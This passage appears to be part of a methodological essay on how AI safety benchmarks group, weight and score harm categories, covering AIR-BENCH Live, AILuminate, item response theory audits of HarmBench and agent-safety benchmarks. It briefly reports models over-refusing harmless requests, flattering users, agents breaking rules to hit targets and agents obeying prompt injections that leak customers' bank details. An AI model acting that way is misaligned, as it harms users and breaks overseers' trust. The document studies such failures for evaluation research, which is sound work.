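The last category is so large because the researchers created most of its leaves by crossing pairs of lists. They combined discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics, such as race, caste and age, to get 60 leaves, and privacy violations with types of sensitive data to get another 72. Discrimination and privacy make up 42% of all the leaves. The researchers acknowledge that companies don't usually try to address each of the 72 privacy risks separately. Crossing the lists makes a test less likely to overlook, say, location data, but it also gives privacy almost twice as many leaves as system and operational risks, which have 38, without anyone having to decide that privacy matters almost twice as much.

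*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) turns this scheme into a benchmark that grows with new legislation. Naphade describes software that searches government sources for new rules, matches each rule to an existing leaf or proposes a new one, and passes its decisions to a person for review. It has added 21 leaves, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that define it), autonomous cyberattacks and fake media in elections, bringing the total to 335.

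The 21 new leaves make up 6.3% of the total. A model that scored 0.60 on the 314 old leaves could therefore score from 0.56 to 0.63 on all 335, even with the old prompts unchanged. A developer comparing scores from before and after such an update should recalculate them using only the leaves in both versions.

### How 14 models scored

Naphade tested 14 models on 2,680 prompts, eight for each leaf. GPT-5.4-mini scored each response as 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer, and 0 for full compliance. The table shows each model's overall score and its lowest score among the 43 level-3 categories, the level just above the leaves. (There are 43 instead of 45 because the table of results treats each pair of crossed lists as one category.)

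| Model | Overall | Lowest level-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.21 (automated decision-making) |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.03 (erotic content) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 | 0.04 (automated decision-making) |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.60 | 0.00 (advice in regulated industries) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 | 0.16 (erotic content) |
| Kimi K2 | 0.58 | 0.00 (three categories) |
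| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.00 (monetized sexual content) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.00 (misinformation) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.53 | 0.00 (two categories) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.52 | 0.00 (two categories) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.48 | 0.01 (automated decision-making) |
| Mistral Large | 0.17 | 0.00 (17 categories) |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because moderation software blocked every prompt before it reached them, so the scores don't measure how the models themselves behave. Blocking the prompts may protect the public as well as a refusal would, but the test did not show how many harmless requests the same software blocks.

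Claude Haiku 4.5 has the best overall score, 0.89, among the models that did answer. It scored 1.00 in 23 of the 43 categories, but only 0.21 on automated decision-making and 0.42 on advice in heavily regulated industries. A bank that wants a model to help assess loan applications would learn more from those two scores than from the overall one. No model that received the prompts scored above 0.21 on automated decision-making, so the models may not classify such requests as harmful.

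### Gemini 2.5 Pro against Kimi K2

Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Kimi K2 by 0.60 to 0.58 when every leaf category counts equally. If we average the 43 level-3 scores in Naphade's table, so that discrimination counts no more than misinformation, Kimi leads by 0.577 (24.80/43) to 0.564 (24.25/43). Kimi scored higher in 22 of these categories, Gemini scored higher in 18, and they tied in three.

Most of the change comes from discrimination, where Gemini scored 0.63 and Kimi 0.49. If discrimination still has 60 of the 335 leaves, it adds 60 × 0.14 / 335 = 0.025 to Gemini's overall lead when every leaf counts equally, which is about the whole lead. It adds only 0.14 / 43 = 0.003 when the 43 categories count equally. The misinformation scores are all consistent with multiples of 1/16, the only possible averages for a single leaf of eight prompts. If misinformation has just one leaf and discrimination has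 60, discrimination counts 60 times as much when every leaf counts equally.

Neither lead exceeds sampling error. Kimi's lead of 0.013 has a standard error of about 0.027, based on how much the difference between the two models varies across the 43 categories. Gemini's published lead of 0.02 would have a standard error of about 0.013 if all 2,680 prompts were independent. But they are 670 prompts in four languages each, and if the translations add no new information, the standard error is about 0.027. Both estimates for Gemini's lead ignore that the models answered the same prompts, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The fairest conclusion is that the two models tie, and that which one scores higher depends on the weights.

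Scores for single leaves are much less precise. With eight independent prompts and a true score of 0.5, the standard error is up to 0.18. If the translations add no independent information, each leaf has only two distinct prompts and the standard error is up to 0.35. The 335 leaves therefore mainly provide coverage, and the benchmark can't measure how a model behaves on most of them.

The wording of the prompts mattered more for these two models than the weights did. Naphade also ran the 14 models on the older 2024 prompts, with the same judge. Kimi scored 0.81 and Gemini 0.68 on those prompts, but Kimi scored 0.62 and Gemini 0.63 on the new English ones. Kimi's 13-point lead disappeared, while changing the weights changed the gap between the two models by only about 3 points.

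### Detail without extra weight

A fine scheme is useful for finding prompts, even if nobody wants to use it to set the weights. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces a safety filter, argues that a broad instruction produces only a few typical examples of a harm, while narrow subcategories make the software that writes the examples cover more of the harm. For example, a model told only to write 100 fraud requests may write 60 phishing emails.

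Designers can use one level of a category scheme to collect data and another to report results. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) used 55 subcategories to find varied images, then labeled those images with 15 broader categories. *DANGERLENS* (2026) mapped the detailed categories of earlier benchmarks onto eight kinds of harm and averaged the eight equally. Dividing one of the eight into 20 parts would leave its weight at one eighth.

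This only moves the choice of weights up a level. We could give each of the AIR scheme's four top-level categories a weight of 25%, instead of the 12% to 46% they get from their leaves. If we average the level-3 scores within each category and then average the four results, Kimi leads Gemini by 0.577 to 0.569. We would still have to defend the claim that there are four main kinds of harm and that they matter equally.

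### How AILuminate turns 12 hazards into a grade

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry association that develops standard tests for AI. Between two versions, its designers changed the rule for combining harms. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes a trial version with seven hazards and 43,090 prompts. Hate accounted for 27,250 of them because the designers inserted the names of many protected groups into the same sentence templates. Pooling all the responses would have made hate 63% of the score.

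They instead graded each of the seven hazards separately and used the worst grade as the overall grade, to avoid overstating a model's safety. Five of the 13 models got the worst possible overall grade, "high risk". Only three of those five were graded high risk on every hazard, so the other two did better on at least one.

Version 1.0 has 12 hazards, including violent crimes, privacy, defamation and suicide, with 1,000 official test prompts for each. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILuminate* that the overall grade now depends on the percentage of unsafe responses across all 12,000 prompts. Because every hazard has the same number of prompts, each has a weight of one twelfth, and averaging over prompts gives the same result as averaging over hazards.

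The grade also depends on a reference system. The designers take the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and use the worse of their scores as the reference. Let $S^*$ be the tested system's percentage of unsafe responses divided by the reference's.

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses unsafe |
| Very Good | $S^*$ at most 0.5 |
| Good | $S^*$ between 0.5 and 1.5 |
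| Fair | $S^*$ from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | $S^*$ of 3 or more |

The same thresholds apply to each hazard, but a system can get a good overall grade and a poor grade on one hazard. Suppose the reference gives 10 unsafe responses on each of the 12 hazards, or 120 in total. A system gives 2 unsafe responses on each of 11 hazards and 35 on the twelfth, indiscriminate weapons. Its grade for weapons is Poor, because 35/10 = 3.5, but its overall grade is Very Good, because (22 + 35)/120 = 0.475. The trial version's worst-grade rule would have given it the lowest available overall grade.

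The number of categories can change this grade too. AILuminate's definition of indiscriminate weapons lists chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. If each type were a separate hazard with its own 1,000 prompts, there would be 16 hazards. If all the rates stayed the same, the reference would give 160 unsafe responses and the system would give 22 + 5 × 35 = 197, so $S^*$ would be 1.23 and the overall grade would fall from Very Good to Good.

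MLCommons' public results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, lists one overall grade for each system and links to a detailed report. A buyer who cares about a particular hazard needs that report. Ghosh and colleagues warn that a result's margin of error can span several grades. They think the largest source of error is the software that evaluates the responses. They tuned it to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe ones.

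### Averages, worst categories and severity weights

Case-weighted and category-weighted averages both let good results on some harms make up for bad results on others. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) used a category-weighted average in *SalamahBench* to measure how often harmful prompts succeed with Arabic models. They rendered 8,270 prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties, and found that a model's average can hide harm categories in which changing the dialect made the model less safe. Averages are reasonable if the harms are comparable and the weights reflect how much each harm matters.

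Scoring a model by its worst category prevents this kind of compensation. It also removes the incentive to add easy categories, and splitting a harm into ten identical parts doesn't change the true score. But the measured score tends to get worse as categories get smaller, for the reason given in the previous section. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of refusing each harmful prompt. With 12 categories of 1,000 prompts, its worst measured refusal rate would be about 88% or 89%. With 335 leaves of eight independent prompts, there is about an 82% chance that at least one leaf would have a measured refusal rate of 50% or less.

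The worst-category rule also barely separates the models that Naphade tested, because seven of the 12 that answered the prompts have a lowest level-3 score of 0.00. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose lowest score is 0.16, would rise from joint fourth to second, behind Claude Haiku 4.5. That 0.16 is for erotic content, which many people would consider less serious than bomb-making.

Severity weights are meant to fix that problem by counting graver harms more heavily. In its trial version, MLCommons thought that different hazards would probably need different thresholds, and gave child abuse material as an example of an extremely high risk. Yet neither AILuminate's overall grade nor AIR-BENCH Live's overall score gives extra weight to graver harms.

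The weights are hard to choose. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models notice dangerous actions by household robots, rates injuries on four levels, from those that need no medical treatment to those that threaten life. This ranks harms by severity but doesn't establish how many cuts are as bad as one death. Comparing physical injuries with defamation or election fraud is even harder.

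To see how severity weights can change a safety score, we can give ten times the normal weight to six level-3 categories: violent acts, weapons, support for malicious groups, child sexual abuse, other harm to children, and suicide and self-injury. Both the choice of categories and the factor of ten are arbitrary.

| Rule | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every leaf counts equally (published) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
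| Every level-3 category counts equally | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Every top-level category counts equally | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Six grave harms count ten times as much | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Lowest level-3 category | 0.16 | 0.00 |

A company could combine two of these rules by publishing an average and setting a minimum score for a few grave harms. It would need to choose those harms before seeing the results and use many more than eight prompts for each.

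### When one response fits two harms

Harms often overlap, but all of these rules assume that each case belongs to one category. For example, a model that encourages violence against an ethnic group produces both hate and incitement to a violent crime, and AILuminate's definition of violent crimes includes hate-motivated ones. In the AIR scheme, publishing someone's private details to harass them is a leaf under harassment, but it also violates their privacy.

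AILuminate assigns each prompt to one hazard. Human raters then decide whether the response is unacceptable under *any* hazard, without choosing which. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this can count a failure under the wrong hazard. If a prompt about defamation leads a model to help with a nonviolent crime, the failure counts toward the model's defamation grade. The overall grade is unaffected because each response counts once, but a developer relying on the hazard grades could work on the wrong problem.

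Suppose a test has 900 prompts that concern only hate, 900 that concern only violent crime and 100 that concern both. The model gives unsafe responses to 2% of the first two groups and to half of the third. The unsafe rates then depend on where the 100 prompts go:

| The 100 shared prompts count as | Hate | Violent crime | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 6.8% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Violent crime | 2.0% | 6.8% | 4.5% |
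| Both | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% |

When a prompt that fits both hazards gets only one label, whoever sorts the prompts decides which hazard looks dangerous. Giving it both labels makes the problem visible in both hazards' results but counts the prompt twice in the total. The evaluators could avoid the double counting by using both labels for the hazard results and counting each prompt once in the overall score, which would give 6.8% for each hazard and 4.5% overall.

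Some designers try to write categories that don't overlap. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) presents 66 types of harm and a test meant to show that none is already covered by another. Avoiding overlap may make the definitions clearer, but a single response can still cause two of the harms.

Others merge the categories that are hardest to tell apart. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small safety filter that groups AILuminate's 12 hazards into broader categories, either because a hazard has too little training data or because the filter has trouble distinguishing two hazards. It combines defamation and hate into one category for attacks on an identifiable target. This removes disagreements over which of the two labels applies, but developers can no longer see from the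 filter's output which one occurred.

*ATBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, labels every unsafe run in three ways: where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. If an agent obeys instructions hidden on a web page and sends out a customer's bank details, the web page, the agent's mistake and the resulting harm each get a separate label, though the harm could still fit under either privacy or financial harm. The three lists have 8, 14 and 10 categories, which makes 1,120 possible combinations. If an evaluator gave every combination the same number of cases, the length of the lists would again set the weights.

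## Testing whether a harm category measures one behavior

Averages, worst-category rules and severity weights all start from a fixed list of harms, but whether two kinds of request belong in one category is partly an empirical question. If one tendency determines how models respond to both, models that refuse more of one kind will also refuse more of the other, and merging the two kinds loses little information. But if models that do well on one kind often do badly on the other, the merged score mixes two behaviors, and two models can get the same score for different reasons.

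Psychologists call the attribute a test is meant to measure its *construct*. Comparing average refusal rates can't show whether two kinds of request measure the same construct. If models refuse 95% of fraud requests but only 60% of requests for song lyrics, the lyrics requests may measure a different construct, or they may measure the same one but be harder for models to recognize as a problem.

### Item response theory

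Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, can separate these explanations. It treats each model as a test-taker and each request as an *item*, which a model passes by refusing. In the two-parameter version, the probability that model i passes item j is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's *ability*, in this case its tendency to refuse. The item's *difficulty*, $b_j$, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. Its *discrimination*, $a_j$, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability near that point. For a model whose ability exceeds an item's difficulty by 1, the chance of passing is 73% if the discrimination is 1 and 95% if it is 3. Software estimates all these numbers together from a table of which models passed which items.

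If there is only one ability and every discrimination is positive, a model with more of it has a better chance on *every* item. Differences in difficulty can explain why all models do worse on lyrics than on fraud, but they can't explain these invented refusal rates:

| | Fraud | Song lyrics |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 95% | 40% |
| Model Y | 80% | 70% |

The fraud items imply that X has the higher ability, and the lyrics items imply that Y does. Unless the differences are due to chance, the responses need more than one *dimension*, meaning that each model needs more than one ability score. The formula then adds up the contributions of d abilities:

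$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_{k=1}^{d} a_{jk}(\theta_{ik} - b_{jk})}}$$

Extra dimensions give the formula more freedom to fit the data, including the noise. Researchers therefore hide some of the responses and check how well each version predicts them. A common measure is *log-loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the formula gave to what happened, and a lower value is better. When the formula gives a model an 80% chance of passing, the loss is 0.22 if the model passes and 1.61 if it fails.

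### The HarmBench audit

HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, combines five benchmarks into one score. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined whether any of these benchmarks measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of the five looked like candidates, but models passed 92% to 94% of items on average on three of them, which leaves too little variation to analyze. On the fourth, HarmBench, models passed 67%.

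The audit covered 81 models, the newest from November 2025, and 398 HarmBench items. Two language models had graded each response, and the researchers counted it as a pass only if both gave the top grade. They fitted each version of the formula to 80% of the responses and predicted the other 20%, repeating this with five random splits.

HarmBench has two category schemes. One has three categories based on the requested task: 199 *standard* items are direct harmful requests, 99 *contextual* items place the request in a longer scenario, and 100 *copyright* items are requests for protected text. The other scheme has seven harm domains, such as cybercrime, misinformation and copyright.

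| Abilities in the formula | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|
| One (best version) | 0.322 |
| Two to ten, without assigned categories | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three: standard, contextual, copyright | 0.258 |
| Seven: one for each harm domain | 0.255 |

Using three abilities instead of one lowered the log-loss in all five splits, by 0.060 to 0.067. Stewart and colleagues conclude that the HarmBench score doesn't isolate one attribute.

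Predicting a 67% chance of passing for every response would give a log-loss of about 0.63. Fitting one ability per model, together with the item parameters, lowers that to 0.322, and fitting three abilities lowers it by only another 0.064. The HarmBench score is therefore a reasonable rough summary of how models differ, even though it mixes behaviors.

The audit also lists a much worse log-loss of 0.470 for one ability with the two-parameter formula, probably because the fitting software failed. The one-parameter formula, which gives every item the same discrimination, is a special case of the two-parameter formula, yet it fitted even the training responses better. The 0.322 is the fairer comparison and comes from a version with a third parameter for each item, a minimum chance of passing.

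### Why three categories serve almost as well as seven

Log-loss was only 0.003 lower with the seven domains than with the three categories, and each log-loss varied by about 0.006 between splits. The seven-domain version also requires estimating 1,363 parameters instead of 1,039, and it scores worse than the three-category version on two standard measures that penalize extra complexity.

The correlations between abilities suggest why the finer scheme adds so little. A model's ability on standard items correlates at 0.785 with its ability on contextual items, but its ability on copyright items correlates at only 0.451 and 0.603 with those two. In the seven-domain version, most correlations among the other six domains are between 0.65 and 0.85, while copyright's correlations with them range from 0.34 to 0.64. Both schemes have the same copyright category, so both already make the most important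 split. Dividing the other 298 items by topic adds less because models that refuse requests about cybercrime also tend to refuse requests about chemical weapons.

Copyright probably separates from the other categories because a model can reproduce a text only if it memorized that text during training. A model that hasn't memorized a song's lyrics can pass without identifying the request as a problem, while one that has may fail even if it reliably refuses to help build a bomb. Copyright items make up a quarter of HarmBench, so a quarter of the score depends partly on memorization.

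Stewart and colleagues then removed the copyright items and tested whether explaining results on the rest required more than one ability. Separate abilities for standard and contextual items gave a log-loss of 0.278, compared with 0.293 for a single ability. The improvement appeared in all five new splits, but at 0.015 it was about a quarter of the improvement on the full benchmark. The researchers caution that this result doesn't establish two distinct behaviors. Someone comparing models could reasonably report copyright separately and merge everything else.

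### Do equally able models from different developers respond alike?

The audit's second test compares models from different developers. If one tendency to refuse determines the responses, two models with the same level of that tendency should have the same chance of passing any given item, whoever developed them. When they don't, psychologists say the item shows *differential item functioning*.

Two groups of models can differ in overall safety without any item functioning differently between them. Models available only through their developers passed 77.6% of items and openly released models passed 50.7%, but no item showed differential functioning between the two groups. The openly released models' lower pass rate was about what their lower ability would predict.

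Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, after sorting them into three bands of similar ability. For each item they calculated an odds ratio across the bands:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_s A_s D_s / N_s}{\sum_s B_s C_s / N_s}$$

In band s, $A_s$ OpenAI models passed and $B_s$ failed, while $C_s$ Anthropic models passed and $D_s$ failed. $N_s$ is the total number of models in the band. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If there were only one band, and 6 of 8 OpenAI models and 2 of 4 Anthropic models passed, the ratio would be (6 × 2)/(2 × 2) = 3.

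To decide which ratios were large enough to flag, the researchers simulated 5,000 datasets with no difference between developers. They set a strict cutoff that at least one item exceeded in only 5% of simulations, and a looser cutoff for each item by itself. The last row of the table uses the 5% level.

| Score used to match the models | Items flagged, strict cutoff | Items flagged, looser cutoff |
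|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 13 | 94 |
| Three scores (standard, contextual, copyright) | 1 | 50 |
| Expected by chance | Fewer than 1 | About 20 |

Merging different behaviors into one category can by itself cause items to be flagged. Suppose that two developers' models both refuse 85% of requests overall, but the first developer's models refuse 94% of copyright requests and 82% of the rest, while the second's refuse 70% of copyright requests and 90% of the rest. If an auditor matches the models on overall score, many copyright items will seem to favor the first developer. Those differences may disappear if the auditor matches the models on their tendency to refuse copyright requests.

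The drop from 13 flagged items to 1 may overstate how similar the developers are. Under the looser cutoff, 50 items were still flagged, well above the roughly 20 expected by chance. Stewart and colleagues also warn that finer matching can hide real differences, because they estimated each ability from the same items they were testing. If one developer trained its models heavily against cybercrime, those models would get higher cybercrime ability scores, and matching on those scores would hide the effect of the training. In the extreme case of one item per category, matched models would have identical results on that item, so no item could be flagged.

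The groups are also small, and models from one developer share training methods, which may have inflated the original 13.

### Refusing too little and refusing too much

The same approach works for whole benchmarks. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated the abilities of 134 models separately on each of eight safety benchmarks. They looked for a few underlying *factors* that could explain the correlations between benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities, two explained 69% and three 77%.

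Some of the benchmarks could be merged. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, the 44-topic benchmark from the previous section, correlated at 0.89. The researchers used 296 HarmBench items, close to the 298 that aren't about copyright, so they probably left out the copyright items, which separate from the rest.

Benchmarks' names and descriptions did not always indicate which ones would share a factor. Do-Not-Answer, a collection of harmful requests, shared a factor with TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. AdvBench, also a collection of harmful requests, shared a different factor with a benchmark about health. These two were the only benchmarks scored by searching responses for fixed phrases, so their shared factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

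Ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, where a model passes by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. If evaluators averaged these benchmarks into one safety score, losses from refusing harmless requests would partly cancel gains from refusing harmful ones.

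Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, reached a different conclusion. They measured how often 21 open models refused harmless requests (*over-refusal*) and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones (*harmful compliance*). The correlation between the two was −0.032, and the researchers describe them as effectively independent. On the same benchmark, four of the models show how widely the combinations vary:

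| Model | Refused harmless requests | Gave unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

With 21 models, the 95% interval for this correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so the result is compatible with a moderate trade-off. It also depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both measures; without it, the correlation in the published figures is about −0.40. The two language models that judged the responses agreed closely on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.990) but poorly on harmful compliance (0.356), and noisy measurements make a correlation look weaker than it is.

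The trade-off found in the larger study therefore seems more reliable as a general pattern, although individual models can avoid it. Studies should report the two rates separately, because a low refusal rate on a mixed set of requests could come from Qwen, which rarely made either mistake, or from DeepSeek, which often gave unsafe answers.

### Agent-safety benchmarks that rank models differently

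"Agent safety" is an even broader label. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, an attack called *prompt injection*. ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break rules to meet a performance target.

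The researchers measured agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same average rank. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so there was no sign that the benchmarks agree.

This test is weak because it could easily miss moderate agreement. Four random rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average, and with 11 models W would have to reach about 0.46 to be significant. InjecAgent also added almost no information, because its attacks never succeeded against 10 of the 11 models. Recalculating W from the published scores, with tied models sharing a rank and a standard correction for ties, gives about 0.19 instead of 0.10, which doesn't change the conclusion.

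The results for individual models are more convincing. Grok 4.20 had the worst score on AgentHarm, at 0.74, while none of the other ten models scored above 0.20. But it was the least vulnerable model on AgentDojo, where 40% of attacks on it succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of rule-breaking on ODCV-Bench, at 12%, but every AgentDojo attack on it succeeded. These differences are far larger than the margins of error, and a single agent-safety score would hide them.

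Even the narrower label "prompt injection" covers very different results. All of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of InjecAgent's did. Within AgentDojo, however, the models ranked similarly across four simulated settings, including banking and travel, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.92. These results strongly support merging the four settings but don't support merging the two benchmarks.

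### Separate kinds of sycophancy

Researchers can also look inside a single model to see whether it produces two behaviors in the same way. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) does this for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The paper separates *sycophantic agreement* from *sycophantic praise*. In sycophantic agreement, a model repeats a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, although it gives the right answer when asked neutrally. In sycophantic praise, it tells the user something like "You are fantastic." The paper compares both with *genuine agreement*, in which the user's claim is true.

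A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over responses that showed a behavior and subtracted the average over responses that didn't. The difference is a *direction* associated with the behavior. Adding this direction to a layer's numbers while the model runs is called *steering*, and it should make the behavior more common. If two behaviors share a mechanism, steering one should also change the other.

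It mostly didn't. The table shows the average changes across the layers of Qwen3-30B, in percentage points.

| Behavior steered | Change in that behavior | Largest change in either of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |

The separation was less clean in a smaller Llama model, where steering praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behavior by 7.9 points. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The two kinds of agreement can look the same in a transcript, but suppressing both may make the model less willing to confirm true statements.

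Earlier researchers had steered "sycophancy" as a single behavior. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction calculated from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each kind of sycophancy, so it can shift several behaviors at once. So an intervention that works on a merged category doesn't prove that the category contains only one behavior.

The evidence is strongest for simple, constructed examples, and the researchers had no realistic benchmark for praise. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), by some of the same researchers, treats explicit praise and subtler validation as expressions of one tendency to flatter. This is compatible with the earlier result, which separated praise from agreement, but it shows that researchers still disagree about where to divide sycophancy.

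A single score can be useful even when it combines behaviors with separate mechanisms. If developers usually train against flattery and false agreement together, the two could rise and fall together across models, and a merged score would rank the models well. But it would be a poor guide to fixing any one model. As *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out, two models with the same sycophancy score may fail for different reasons, such as seeking approval or avoiding conflict, and may need different remedies.

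### Shared and specific harm signals

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, used directions to study 11 harm categories in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones, such as plans for growing cannabis and plans for growing tomatoes. From these pairs they calculated a general harm direction $v_g$ across all categories and a separate direction $v_c$ for each category. They then subtracted from each category's direction the part that it shared with the general one:

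$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g$$

Here $\hat{v}_g$ is the general direction scaled to length 1. The remainder, $\tilde{v}_c$, is specific to the category. If the models detected harm only through the general direction, adding this remainder to a harmless request shouldn't make the request seem harmful.

The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Those for malware, fraud and three other categories had little or no effect, which suggests that they mostly represent the topic. The order of the 11 categories by effect size was similar across the models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. This evidence suggests that merging malware with fraud would hide less about how models recognize harm than merging either with hate.

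Recognizing harm and refusing were also partly separate. In Qwen, the hate remainder raised the share of harmless requests that the model called harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in 1.0% of cases. The remainder for illegal activity raised that share by 5.1 points but caused refusals in 7.1% of cases. Asking a model whether a request is dangerous may therefore give different results from checking whether the model refuses it.

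Adding a category's remainder at one layer also usually strengthened the general harm signal in later layers, so the general and specific signals interact. These results therefore support neither a single harm category nor 11 fully independent ones. All three models are small and date from 2024, and larger ones may differ.

### Dividing by cause, failure or harm

A scheme can have enough categories and still divide cases unhelpfully. *AgentDoG* (2026), which introduces a system for monitoring AI agents, criticizes earlier lists of agent risks for putting prompt injection, which is a cause, beside unauthorized access, which is a result. If hidden instructions lead an agent to open a private account, the incident fits both categories, and splitting each into narrower ones wouldn't remove the overlap.

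*AgentDoG* instead uses *ATBench*'s three separate lists for risk sources, failure modes and harms. *ATBench* gives models complete records of agents' actions and tests whether they can label them correctly. The results therefore measure how well models evaluate agents, not how safely they act as agents. The table shows the share of the 497 unsafe runs that each model labeled correctly. For people, it shows how often three annotators matched the final labels on a sample of 50 runs.

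| | Risk source (8 categories) | Failure mode (14 categories) | Harm (10 categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 13.5% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.8% | 12.6% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.0% | 11.6% | 26.6% |
| Human annotators | 84.7% | 67.3% | 84.7% |

Gemini was much better than Qwen at identifying the source of the risk, but Qwen was better at identifying the harm. The runs were the same, and the lists of sources and harms are almost equally long, so granularity can't explain the reversal. Failure modes were the hardest to identify for people and for most of the models tested, and *ATBench* attributes part of the low scores to categories with similar meanings.

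The choice of list also affects what a developer would fix. Suppose most of an agent's failures expose private data. Sorting them by harm would suggest restricting the agent's access to that data. Sorting them by source might show that most began with instructions hidden on web pages, which would also put the agent's other tasks at risk. Sorting them by failure mode might show that the agent rarely asks for confirmation, in which case requiring approval before it sends anything might prevent most of them.

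## Estimating results for many small groups

However well a scheme divides the cases, it helps only if each category has enough of them to measure. Suppose evaluators want to compare a model's accuracy on two groups of equal size. The number of cases they need in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

Here p is the typical accuracy and δ is the smallest difference they want to detect. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

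Detecting a 5-point difference near 80% accuracy takes n = 7.85 × 0.32 / 0.0025, or about 1,000 cases per group, so forty groups would need about 40,000. A 10-point difference takes about 250 cases per group, and a 1-point difference takes about 25,000. Comparing each group with a precisely known overall average would halve these numbers, but a Bonferroni correction for forty comparisons would roughly double them.

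Real datasets often have far too few examples from small groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and 6 Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 groups defined by race, age and gender, eight have fewer than 10 patients.

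### Partial pooling

Evaluators often leave out small groups or merge them into "other." Some set a minimum size. For example, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a software package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. *Partial pooling* instead gives every group an estimate by combining its own data with the average of the others.

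Suppose a model's overall accuracy is 80%, and the true accuracies of the groups have a standard deviation of 5 points around that average. One group has a measured accuracy of 50%. The pooled estimate for group g is

$$\hat{\mu}_g = \mu + w_g (Z_g - \mu), \qquad w_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_g}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall accuracy, $Z_g$ is the group's measured accuracy and $n_g$ is its number of cases. The weight $w_g$ compares two variances:

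1. The variance of the true accuracies, $\tau^2$, is 0.05² = 0.0025. In practice, evaluators estimate it by subtracting the average sampling variance from the measured variance between groups.
2. The group's sampling variance is $\sigma^2/n_g$. Evaluators can estimate $\sigma^2$ from all the groups together, because a few cases give a poor estimate. Here it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

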